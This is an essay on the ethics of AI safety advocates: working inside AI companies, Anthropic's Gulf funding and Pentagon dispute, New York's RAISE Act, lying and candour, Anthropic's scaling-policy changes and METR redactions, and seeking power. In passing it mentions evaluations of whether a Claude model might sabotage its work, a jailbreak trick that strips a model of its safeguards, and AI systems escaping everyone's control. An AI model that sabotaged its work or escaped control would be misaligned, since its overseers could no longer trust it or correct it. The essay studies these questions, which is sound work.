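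These conditions leave a lot to his judgement at the time, which his colleagues and his shares will already have influenced to some extent. Holden Karnofsky, who also went to work at Anthropic, has been a little more specific. If he ran an AI company, he would stop if a model could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would first ask what stopping could achieve politically. A person in Carlsmith's position could go further by listing, before starting, two or three events that would make him resign, and giving the list to a friend outside the company.

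Carlsmith does not describe himself as having dirty hands. But he believes no company should be imposing this risk, and if he is right, he is helping with something that should not be happening, since Claude's character is a fairly central part of the product. He supports efforts to stop everyone from building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely, and he hopes to do his part in them. Someone who accepts the idea of a moral remainder would probably think his work obliges him to do so.

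### The case for staying outside

Henrik Skaug Sætra, Mark Coeckelbergh and John Danaher took a less favourable view of working inside companies in 2023. They wrote about AI ethicists, people who study the harm AI does to society, and were mainly concerned with the power of large technology companies and how these companies use personal data. An ethicist who wants to be heard may need a company's money, platform or job offer, and by accepting it she strengthens what she criticises. Their example of someone who tried to change a company from within is Timnit Gebru, who seems to have been forced out of Google after writing a paper on the dangers of large language models. She later founded an independent research institute.

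Sætra and his colleagues see real advantages in working inside a company, since an insider can talk directly to the people with power. But a company may use its ethicists to appear to take criticism seriously while changing very little, a practice known as ethics-washing. Insiders may also get used to the company's way of thinking and spend their time on minor technical problems. And if every critic joins, the companies only become stronger, which is the problem of the hundred researchers again. Sætra and his colleagues accept that outsiders can be lonely and easy to ignore. They recommend combining both approaches, but they think fundamental change needs outside pressure and strong government regulation.

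They call this a dirty hands problem, but only some of their cases fit that description. An ethicist who uses a social network to warn people about social networks may look inconsistent, but she has wronged nobody. The worry about minor technical problems also applies only partly to AI catastrophe. If the danger is that nobody knows how to control a very capable system, then finding out how is a major technical problem. Their argument is stronger for people who want a halt, because a company is unlikely to pay its staff to campaign for its own closure.

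They also suggest a useful exercise for anyone with ties to a technology company. She should imagine reporting a serious problem, first to her managers and then in public, and ask whether the managers would resist, ignore or punish her. If she would be afraid to report it, she already knows something about how independent she is. Outsiders should try the exercise too, because many universities and institutes take money from the same companies.

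Sætra and his colleagues say that an outsider's conscience is clear, but by Weber's standard it may not be if she refused a post and a careless person took it.

### Money from the Gulf

Companies also have to decide whom to deal with. In a message to Anthropic's staff that leaked to *WIRED* in July 2025, Dario Amodei said he had decided to seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although he accepted that this would enrich dictators. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that he told staff "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

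Amodei wanted Gulf money because he estimated that at least $100 billion was available and because Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without it. This was a change of policy. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, reports that the company had turned down Saudi money in 2024, citing national security. Amodei blamed a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained an advantage by getting closer to Gulf governments, and said he wished Anthropic were not in this position.

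Amodei was willing to give the investors a share of the profits but no control. He was also happy to sell AI services in the region, according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*, provided that Anthropic did not build data centres there. Drawing the line at control makes sense because the rulers of Abu Dhabi are already rich, and a bit more money will change little about how they govern, whereas a government with a large data centre on its soil might be able to seize the chips or copy the models.

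But, as Amodei himself saw, an investor can have influence without formal control. A company that hopes a government will fund its next round has a reason not to annoy that government. He also worried that the largest sums might come with further demands. Later rounds brought in more Gulf money. Anthropic (2025) listed Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among the significant investors in a $13 billion round in September 2025. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, joined two more rounds in 2026. MGX, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

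The Intercept notes that dissidents in the Emirates face torture, and quotes a law professor, Matthew Tokson, who thinks the investment makes Anthropic's arguments against authoritarian AI look cynical. It also says that MGX's stake is probably small and its influence limited, and does not report that Anthropic has given in to any demand. By Lepora and Goodin's measure, Anthropic's contribution to repression looks slight, since Abu Dhabi hardly needs the profits to pay its police. Selling tools to the security services would be far worse. The deal is not a rotten compromise either, because it does not establish or maintain the regime.

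Amodei's line rests on a principle, but competition strongly influenced where he drew it. He moved it when rivals were taking the money and Anthropic needed more. The best evidence that he will keep to it would be a large investment that Anthropic turned down because the investor wanted some control.

### The Pentagon's terms

In 2026 Amodei took a different position, despite serious consequences. The US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, wanted AI companies to allow "any lawful use" of their models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of people in the United States, and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The department had threatened to stop using Claude, declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, and use a defence production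 law to force it to remove the limits. Amodei wrote that it made little sense to call Claude both a security risk and essential to national security.

Amodei did not object to military work in general. The armed forces were already using Claude to analyse intelligence, plan operations and carry out cyber operations, and he said he wanted this to continue. He had never objected to a particular operation, and he accepted that the military, not a company, makes military decisions.

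The department carried out its threat in March and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The company sued over both decisions. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck one of them down as unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the fear that a model with too many limits might shut down during an operation. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and in November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would.

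Amodei's two refusals rest on different kinds of reason. He rejects mass domestic surveillance, even where it is legal, because he thinks it is incompatible with democracy. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons is that current AI is too unreliable. He says these weapons may one day be critical for national defence, and he offered to help make them work. A more reliable model could therefore remove much of his objection to the weapons, but it would not weaken his objection to surveillance. His position is not dishonest, but he does not share the view of employees who believe that machines should never decide to kill people.

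The limit on surveillance also protects only people in the United States. Amodei supports the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence, and someone in another country might fairly ask why her privacy counts for less. He would have to answer that a government able to watch all its own citizens can also keep them from voting it out. That is a good reason for the distinction if the aim is to protect American democracy, but a poor one if the aim is privacy.

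Refusing probably won't prevent either use, since the department can buy from someone else and Amodei promised to help it change suppliers smoothly. If he had followed the replacement argument, he might have given in and tried to moderate the military's plans from inside. He refused, as George might have, because Anthropic would be the one doing it. Yet he relied on something like the replacement argument when he took money from the Gulf to keep a careful company at the frontier. The two decisions are consistent if he thinks a company may profit alongside bad people but may not do certain things itself. That is a recognisable moral view, though he has not said exactly this.

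The dispute is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than the memo is, because the company says it has lost billions of dollars in business. The Intercept suggests that it also gained a reputation for principle, which has some value. But a company could lose a lot of money defending a mistaken limit. The Pentagon's supporters can argue that elected governments should decide how to defend a country, and Anthropic's supporters can argue that no government may force a company to build whatever the government wants. A company that refuses to sell something leaves the government free to look elsewhere, so its refusal needs less justification than an attempt to control what the military does with other companies' products.

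### New York's weakened law

Compromise with politicians is more ordinary. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill on frontier AI sponsored by Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes. It would have forbidden large developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a bill closer to the milder law California had just adopted. The sponsors accepted her changes, which removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, and she signed the bill in December.

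Much of the bill survived. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that from January 2027 developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. But the public has no right to see the incident reports under the state's public records law. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum first fine has fallen from 2% of annual revenue to 0.2%, and the percentage is lower for bigger companies. However, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general has set up a team to enforce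 the law.

Walzer's candidate also gave something up to get something done, but his deal with the ward boss wronged honest contractors and the community that paid for the schools. It is hard to find anyone with a similar complaint against Bores and Gounardes. New Yorkers are less safe than they would have been under the original bill, but the sponsors could not make the governor sign it, and they did not harm anyone to get her signature on the amended one. They settled for less, and nobody needs to feel guilty about that. People who think they should have held out longer are criticising their judgement.

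In one respect the sponsors had a better reason to bargain than the candidate did. Malkopoulou and Dhar report an argument by the philosopher Yemini that the ward-boss story is not a real case of dirty hands because not everyone has a reason to want that candidate to win. They don't go that far, but they agree that Walzer never shows why the election was so urgent. Nearly everyone, including the people who run the companies, has a reason to want to avoid an AI catastrophe, but this law may not make one much less likely.

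The deal would have been more like Walzer's if the governor had asked for something that would harm other people. Suppose she had agreed to sign only if the law also protected AI companies from lawsuits by people their products had already injured. Those people would have lost a right so that others could be a little safer, and the sponsors would have had to explain to them why it was worth it.

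## May they deceive or withhold the truth?

Bores and Gounardes bargained in the open, and anyone could compare the two versions of their bill. It is harder to judge an advocate who publicly supports a mild AI law but privately wants a complete halt. A legislator who hears her may conclude that she thinks the law is enough. She may have lied to him, or she may only have answered the questions he asked.

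### From lying to keeping a dangerous secret

Priya, an imaginary adviser to a senator, thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone. She would like a halt, but the most she can hope for this year is a law requiring safety tests, and she wants his vote for it. She could keep the truth from him in several ways:

- She lies. He asks how likely she thinks extinction is, and she says 1%.
- She misleads him with true statements. He asks the same question, and she replies that many experts say 1%. Many do, but she says it so that he will think she agrees with them.
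- She keeps silent about her real view. He asks only about the law, and she does not mention that she would prefer a halt.
- She chooses what to emphasise. She tells him about terrorists and about loss of control, but spends 25 minutes of a half-hour meeting on terrorists because they sound less like science fiction.
- She withholds dangerous information. She knows a trick that strips a popular model of its safeguards, and she declines to describe it at his public hearing.

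Lying to the senator is the plainest wrong here, because he meant to rely on the answer. Misleading him with the experts' figure is about as bad, though some philosophers think it slightly better because he could have noticed that Priya had not answered and asked again. Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that the choice between lying and misleading seldom makes a moral difference. In this case, the senator seems to gain nothing from being misled rather than lied to.

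Her silence about the halt is wrong because of her job. He employs her for her judgement, so he can fairly assume she would mention something this important. A lobbyist for the law would not owe him as much, because he knows a lobbyist's job is to promote it.

Priya could dirty her hands by lying to the senator, misleading him, or staying silent when he trusts her as an adviser, if the law really would prevent something far worse and she could not win his vote honestly. She would still owe him the truth afterwards. Choosing what to emphasise would seldom dirty her hands, because nobody can say everything in half an hour, but it becomes misleading if she plans the meeting so that he leaves thinking loss of control is a minor worry. She wrongs nobody by refusing to describe the trick, provided she says that she is refusing, so that the senator knows there is something he has not heard. She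 should still describe it to the company that makes the model, which can fix the fault.

### Weber and Bok on the duty to tell the truth

Weber attacked the idea that people must tell the truth whatever happens. Some Germans who believed this had concluded that their country should publish all its documents about the origins of the First World War, especially those that put the blame on Germany. Weber probably had in mind Kurt Eisner, Bavaria's socialist prime minister, who released extracts from diplomatic reports in November 1918. He complained that one-sided publication had led to one-sided confessions of guilt. He thought this stirred up passions and so obscured the truth, which only a methodical investigation by neutral investigators could have established. Any other procedure, he thought, might do a nation damage that would take decades to repair.

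This is an argument against partial disclosure, and it does little to justify lying. Weber also took sides in the dispute. A few months later, he helped write a memorandum for the German delegation at Versailles disputing that Germany alone was to blame for the war. Governments seldom invite neutral investigators to examine embarrassing documents, so a partial release may be the only one the public ever gets.

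An engineer who leaks one AI company's emails about a failed safety test faces the same difficulty. Readers may decide that this company is the most reckless, although its rivals never ran the test. By Weber's reasoning, she should first find out whether an outside investigator could examine all the companies. If the companies refused, she would have to answer for the results whether she leaked the emails or kept quiet.

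The philosopher Sissela Bok proposed a stricter test in *Lying* (1978). She held that lies need a justification that truthful statements ordinarily do not, so people tempted to lie should first look for an honest alternative. If they find none, they should ask whether they could defend the lie openly to reasonable people, including those they mean to deceive. They need not announce the lie in advance, which would defeat its purpose. Drivers, for example, can agree to a policy of unmarked police cars without knowing where the cars are. Bok also wanted would-be liars to consult others where they can, because liars tend to exaggerate the good their lies will do and overlook the damage to trust.

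Priya's 1% figure fails Bok's test because she has an honest alternative. She can tell the senator that she would prefer a halt but that the law is still worth his vote. She also could not defend the lie in public. A rule that let advisers understate a danger to get a good law passed would also let advisers who think AI is harmless exaggerate its benefits, and senators could then trust neither group. The test does allow some lies. For example, an engineer who catches thieves copying a dangerous model could give them a false password, and nearly everyone would approve.

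The test is less reliable when people only imagine how the public would respond, because someone who is sure that the world is about to end will easily imagine a reasonable public that agrees with her.

### Leahy and Alfour's charge of lying

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, colleagues at the AI start-up Conjecture, accused many of their fellow advocates of lying. Their essay, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, was a response to people who had told them that a halt would be wonderful but was not feasible, and that asking for one would cost them influence. The argument runs roughly as follows:

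1. Many advocates believe that in a saner world all progress towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across the board, would already have stopped. They also think there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies if it doesn't.
2. In public they say much more about milder policies, such as responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises stricter safeguards as its models become more capable.
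3. Listeners predictably conclude that these advocates think companies can safely carry on.
4. Hiding one's beliefs in a way that predictably leads people to believe something false is lying.
5. These advocates are therefore lying.

Leahy and Alfour also had a practical grievance, because every advocate who kept quiet made it harder for the others to speak. They said people had often told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them about a halt, when they knew from private conversations that many did not.

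The claim about what advocates believe is weaker than it looks. The essay singled out Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whose work had influenced the scaling policies, and he replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would be safer, usually adding that it would be costly and politically difficult. Another commenter roughly estimated the chance of doom at 35%, falling to 25% if an American president ordered a pause in building larger models, 5% with a good regulator enforcing something like scaling policies, and 3% with a full international halt lasting ten years or more. On those estimates, the regulator provides nearly all the benefit of a worldwide halt and far more than the presidential order would, so someone who believes them and campaigns for a regulator is not hiding anything.

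The definition of lying is also too broad. One commenter pointed out that a person who takes iron tablets once a week and never mentions it leaves people with a false belief about her diet, yet nobody thinks she is a liar. Silence deceives only when the listener has some reason to expect to be told.

One reader objected to Leahy and Alfour's argument by drawing a comparison with minimum-wage campaigns. Someone who wants $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. She is honest as long as she does not deny, when it comes up, that she would like $20. This seems right, and it clears many of the advocates whom Leahy and Alfour accused. But voters already know that people campaigning for $15 might want more. A legislator who has just learned what a scaling policy is may not know that the expert explaining it would rather close the laboratory.

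One commenter had interviewed people in AI policy while helping to assess a grant. He thought many of them feared an AI takeover most but talked to officials about bioweapons, because officials found bioweapons easier to take seriously. He did not call this lying, since they believed in both dangers, but he worried that nearly everyone in a position to warn governments about the larger danger was choosing not to. He had also found established advocates wary of newcomers who might embarrass them, and he suspected that this put some pressure on newcomers to tone down their views. If so, that pressure is more serious than the advocates' own silence, because it also keeps officials from hearing what other people would have told them.

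He would have called it a lie if they had played down the takeover risk when someone asked them directly. Another commenter offered the example of a 2023 Senate hearing, where Senator Peters asked Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, how much risk artificial general intelligence posed and how soon. Matheny said that he didn't know, and recommended audits and controls on computing power whether artificial general intelligence was near or far. The commenter, who thought he knew Matheny's views, found the answer evasive but was unsure whether to call it a lie. The answer is poor evidence of a lie, because a careful person may well not know.

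Leahy and Alfour also said that these people were lying "for personal gain", meaning influence they hoped to use well. Most readers would take that to mean selfishness, so the phrase comes close to being a lie by the essay's own definition.

Much of the dispute would disappear if advocates said both what they ideally want and what they are asking for now, which Priya could do in one sentence.

### Speaking bluntly, and honesty about lying

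Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt, thinks that candour also works better. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker. If an adviser seems embarrassed to mention extinction, the official she is briefing will be embarrassed too, but if she treats it as a serious and fairly obvious concern, he may do the same. Soares pointed to the endorsements coming in for his and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, some from people with no history in AI safety. These are encouraging, but they are a selective sample, because authors don't usually publish refusals.

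Soares's advice will not reassure a listener who suspects that advocates would lie to save the world. The suspicion is reasonable. If an advocate thinks eight billion lives depend on a vote, a lie to one senator looks trivial by comparison. FTX also gave outsiders a vivid example of where such reasoning might lead.

In 2018, Yudkowsky proposed a rule he calls meta-honesty. A person should not lie when an unusually honest person wouldn't, and if someone sincerely asks when she would lie, she should answer with complete honesty. For example, he says openly that he would lie to Nazis to protect people hiding in his attic. To stop questioners from using the rule to extract secrets, he adds that they should ask about general circumstances and not try to find out whether anyone is in the attic today.

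A senator could therefore ask Priya whether she would ever lie to a legislator to prevent an AI catastrophe. If she says yes, he can discount what she tells him. If she says no, her commitment makes a later lie much more damaging. But a determined liar will also lie about when she lies, so the rule mostly helps people who want to be trustworthy and need a way to show it.

Yudkowsky's demand that people be honest about their lying also asks for less than Bok's test does in one respect. An advocate could satisfy it by admitting that she would deceive any politician for a one-in-a-million reduction in risk. That policy would fail Bok's test, because the politicians couldn't accept it. Yudkowsky rules it out only through his other demand, about what an unusually honest person would do.

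### Does candour cost influence?

The public seems willing to hear blunt warnings. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, 64% thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Both sponsors wanted answers like these. Even if the figures are right, politicians know that voters can tell a pollster AI should slow down and then not think about it when they vote.

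Two public statements offer a slightly better comparison. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and it does not seem to have harmed their standing with governments. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but the three company heads did not. People may risk fairly little by saying that AI could kill everyone and more by saying that companies should stop. Or the company heads may simply have disagreed with the ban.

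A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay made the same distinction between warning of a danger and endorsing a remedy. He thought climate scientists had helped their cause by saying publicly that climate change was a real risk, but that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had done substantial harm. He was happy to say that he would press a button to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence for 50 years, but he did not think a generic government pause would be good policy.

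Advocates' reports conflict on how candor is received. ControlAI, a British campaign group with ties to Leahy, briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 and told them plainly about the risk of extinction. By December 2025, more than 100 had backed its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI. But the comments on the 2023 essay also include a second-hand story about someone in Washington who lost standing for admitting to worrying about an AI takeover.

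This is weak evidence either way. ControlAI counted its own successes, and a politician risks little by adding a name to a list. The Washington story has no name, date or details. Advocates who lost access by speaking bluntly may have left politics, and those who softened their message can't know what they would have achieved by being blunt. A better test would be to send the same adviser to a few hundred legislative offices, choose at random which ones hear the blunt version, and record which offices invite her back and how the legislators vote.

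A blunt message could also lose Priya meetings and still win her more votes. If a mild message gets her 30 meetings and wins a vote in one out of ten, she wins three votes. If a blunt message gets her only 20 meetings but wins a vote in one out of five, she wins four.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The dispute over Anthropic's safety commitments is about promises. In September 2023 the company adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped that requirement. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

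Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the change. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build some of the strictest safeguards alone. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Semafor reported that one executive gave the commercial reason more plainly, telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to *Business Insider*.

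A broken promise was a lie only if the person who made it did not mean to keep it. Anthropic announced the change in 2026 and explained it, so the charge of deception has to concern the years before, when people may have relied on a promise that was less firm than it sounded.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the new version and defends it, replies that anyone should have expected such a new kind of policy to change dramatically. Before joining Anthropic, he had written that commitments like these could include an exception for when a less careful rival was about to overtake the company. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky was consistent, but he objects to the other employees' conduct and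 to the policy, which he read as containing no such exception.

Anthropic says that it always planned the policy as a "living document". That explains changes to the tests and safeguards well enough, but it is less convincing as an explanation for changing the promise to pause, which many people thought was the whole point. Anthropic could foresee in 2023 that its competitors might not stop, and it could have added a sentence to the policy saying what would happen if they didn't. Some smaller changes were also hard to see. For example, the 2023 version committed the company to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and later versions dropped this commitment without mentioning it in the list of changes.

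There is therefore fairly strong evidence that people came away with a false belief, but much weaker evidence that anyone at Anthropic intended it. Employees who said the policy was binding may have believed it. If the leaders knew they would drop the promise under pressure and still let staff use it to recruit people, they misled those people by staying silent, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

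The old promise may also have made Anthropic less honest. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that crossing a threshold could force the company to pause or pay for very expensive safeguards, which gave it a reason not to admit that it had crossed one. Under the new policy, an admission has less serious consequences for the company. Anthropic's admission in November that it had met a threshold is some evidence for this argument, although METR's review suggests that the admission may have come months late.

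Anthropic may still pause despite dropping the promise. On 30 November the British MP David Reed asked the Foreign Office about a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier model. In a reply published in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the minister neither confirmed nor denied that Anthropic had made such a decision.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, states in a note at the top that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had given METR internal data, interviews with staff and a private version of its August risk report. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range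 of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

The private risk report also differed from the public one. In public, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its work a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a speedup just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

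The public sentence was probably Anthropic's honest best guess. But the company's own policy calls for a warning at doubling, so readers had a particular interest in how close doubling was. Leaving out the doubt was at least a poor choice of emphasis, and it misled anyone who took the sentence to mean that the threshold was comfortably far away. In Anthropic's favour, it gave METR the version that included the doubt and allowed METR to publish the criticism, which people who set out to deceive do not usually do.

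METR's other findings about Anthropic's candour are mixed. In March, METR (2026) judged that the company had generally presented the evidence clearly in a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey with too few people and vague questions. This second finding criticises Anthropic's reasoning, which could have been sincere even if it was weak.

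Anthropic said it made the November redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." If faster development makes a catastrophe more likely, this information is dangerous in much the same way as Priya's trick. It is also worth a lot of money to Anthropic. Any AI company can give the same reason for hiding almost anything useful, and an outsider cannot tell whether the company is withholding the information for safety or profit.

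Readers can at least tell that something is missing, because METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for letting METR in and accepted the redactions as a condition of that access, though he wanted fewer of them. He also supported a call for Congress to subpoena the company.

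Weber wanted a methodical inquiry by people outside the dispute instead of one-sided documents, and METR's investigation comes close to that. Its weakness is that the company under investigation decided how much of the evidence everyone else could see.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of British MPs, asked Anthropic for the full report in late November. Pip White, who heads the company's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December. White (2026) accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and gave the company until 11 December.

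Byrne's request is a better test of Anthropic's two possible motives than anything Anthropic could say about itself. Bok's reasonable public might well accept a rule that lets companies keep information from their rivals if it would speed those rivals up and someone independent has checked it. It would be much less likely to accept a rule that also lets companies keep the evidence from elected legislators who promise secrecy. Anthropic could fairly object that committees leak, but it could deal with that by letting a few members read the report in a locked room without taking copies. If it refuses even this, it will need a reason other than keeping information from rivals, because MPs are not its rivals.

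## May they seek power for themselves?

Anthropic can decide what British MPs learn about its models because it builds them. Its founders wanted such a position because they feared what more careless builders would do, and other AI safety advocates have sought money, office or influence for similar reasons. Weber would not have objected to this in itself. He called power an unavoidable means of politics and counted the instinct for it among a politician's normal qualities, as long as the politician used it to serve a cause. An advocate who wants even a weak reporting law needs some power, or some influence over people who have it, but the claim that she and her friends should control the technology is much harder to defend.

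### An argument in four premises

The case for seeking control of AI usually runs like this:

1. Someone will control advanced AI.
2. People who care about safety would use that control better than whoever would otherwise have it.
3. They can get it by acceptable means.
4. They will still care about safety once they have it.

If all four are true, safety-minded people have a good reason to try. But trying can also do harm, even if they fail. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if a careless company wins the race to build advanced AI and 10% if a careful one does. A founder who starts a careful company has a 1 in 4 chance of winning, but her entry makes everyone hurry, which adds 2 percentage points to the risk whoever wins. If she is certain to stay careful, the overall risk falls from 20% to 19.5%. If she has an even chance of becoming as careless as her rivals, it rises to 20.75%.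 With these invented numbers, she has to be more than 80% sure that she will stay careful before entering lowers the risk.

Perhaps no one will control advanced AI. Governments might agree to stop its development, or so many companies and states might share control that none of them has much. The systems might also escape everyone's control, which is what many advocates fear most, and then their owner's good intentions would matter little. A careful founder can answer that she would be more likely to stop in time, and she may be right, but a law could also make companies stop.

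An advocate can seek power by raising money, hiring people and persuading voters without wronging anyone, as long as she is honest about it. But building a dangerous technology to stay ahead of others puts people at risk who never agreed to it. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be in a position to do this, even though he works for one. A founder who does it needs to show that it was necessary, and even if it was, she is still accountable for the risk.

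### Why a sincere belief is weak evidence

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, gave an evolutionary reason to distrust anyone who feels sure they would rule well, including oneself. A man who took over an ancestral tribe could use his position to have more children and feed them better. But the tribe would not have backed a man who announced this plan, and people are not perfect liars. Evolution could therefore have favoured men who honestly believed that the old leaders were corrupt and that everyone would be better off under new ones. Once in charge, such a man would enjoy power and feel that he deserved its rewards.

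The future tyrant and the future good ruler are both sincere and feel equally righteous, so the feeling is weak evidence of which one a person is. Suppose that 90% of the people who would rule well feel sure they would, and that 80% of those who would rule badly also feel sure they would rule well. Someone who starts out thinking he has a 50% chance of ruling well should raise that only to about 53% because he feels sure.

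Yudkowsky concluded that people should refuse to cheat their way to power, even when cheating seems good for the tribe. He still thought that results are what ultimately matter, and he argued that creatures with minds like ours get better results by following this rule than by deciding case by case.

The evolutionary story is hard to test, and many hunter-gatherer bands seem to have had no strong chief to replace. But the argument depends only on the historical observation that many people who ruled terribly had sincerely expected to rule well, and there is plenty of evidence for that.

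A founder might reply that if power corrupts everyone, it will corrupt her rivals too, and she has at least thought about the danger. This is a fair reply if somebody must have unchecked power. Otherwise, it better supports arrangements under which nobody has to trust one person that far. She might also point out that Yudkowsky's rule forbids cheating, and that starting a company is legal. That is true, but her belief that she would handle AI better than other people is the kind of belief he was warning about, so the doubt about her judgement remains.

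Yudkowsky did not apply his rule to a well-designed AI, which he thought would no more become corrupt than start to bleed. This helps explain how he could argue this way while working at an institute that then hoped to build a superintelligent AI. But people, whose minds he distrusted, would still have had to decide what the AI should value and when to switch it on. Today's models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may have picked up some of our attitudes to power.

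### Experiments on power

In everyday life it is hard to tell whether power corrupts people or corrupt people seek power. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem by assigning power at random. They made 162 Swiss business students leaders and let each of them divide real money. A leader could choose a default split, a slightly more equal one, or a selfish one in which he gained 50 points and his followers lost 60. Leaders had either one follower or three, and some also had a very selfish option, in which they gained 150 points and their followers lost 180. The estimated chance of a selfish choice was 39% for leaders with the least power and 78% for those with the most.

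In a second experiment, students first said what a responsible leader would do, and only about 3% picked the selfish split. The experimenters then put 168 of them in charge for fifteen rounds and gave some extra power after the fifth round and again after the tenth. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish split, 47% of those with little power never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with more power. Students who scored high on a test of honesty behaved better at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

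That finding counts against the view that good character is enough, but Bendahan and colleagues changed the temptation along with the power. A selfish leader with one follower took 60 points from that person, while a leader with three took 20 from each. The very selfish option also tripled the prize, so the students may have been responding to a better offer. The result is still relevant because whoever controls advanced AI would also be offered large rewards, but it may be weaker evidence that power changes a person than the word "corruption" suggests.

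*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) used almost the same game with 149 leaders at another European university and confirmed only part of the result. Of the leaders with the very selfish option, 51% chose selfishly, compared with 25% of those without it. The number of followers barely affected their choices, although leaders with three followers scored about 7 points lower on a 100-point measure of principled moral reasoning. The effect of the extra option stopped being statistically significant when the researchers put back 14 leaders they had left out because their sessions were too small to be properly anonymous.

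Other psychologists think the main problem is who gets power. *Cheating at the Top* (Kim and Guinote, 2021) reports five studies with 1,366 people. In one, 179 employees threw virtual dice and reported the total, knowing that 14 or more would qualify them for well-paid extra work. The program always produced a total of 12, but 63 people claimed at least 14. Managers were more likely to lie than other staff, but the difference was no longer significant after controlling for dominance, a tendency to be forceful and get one's own way. Giving people power at random had inconsistent effects.

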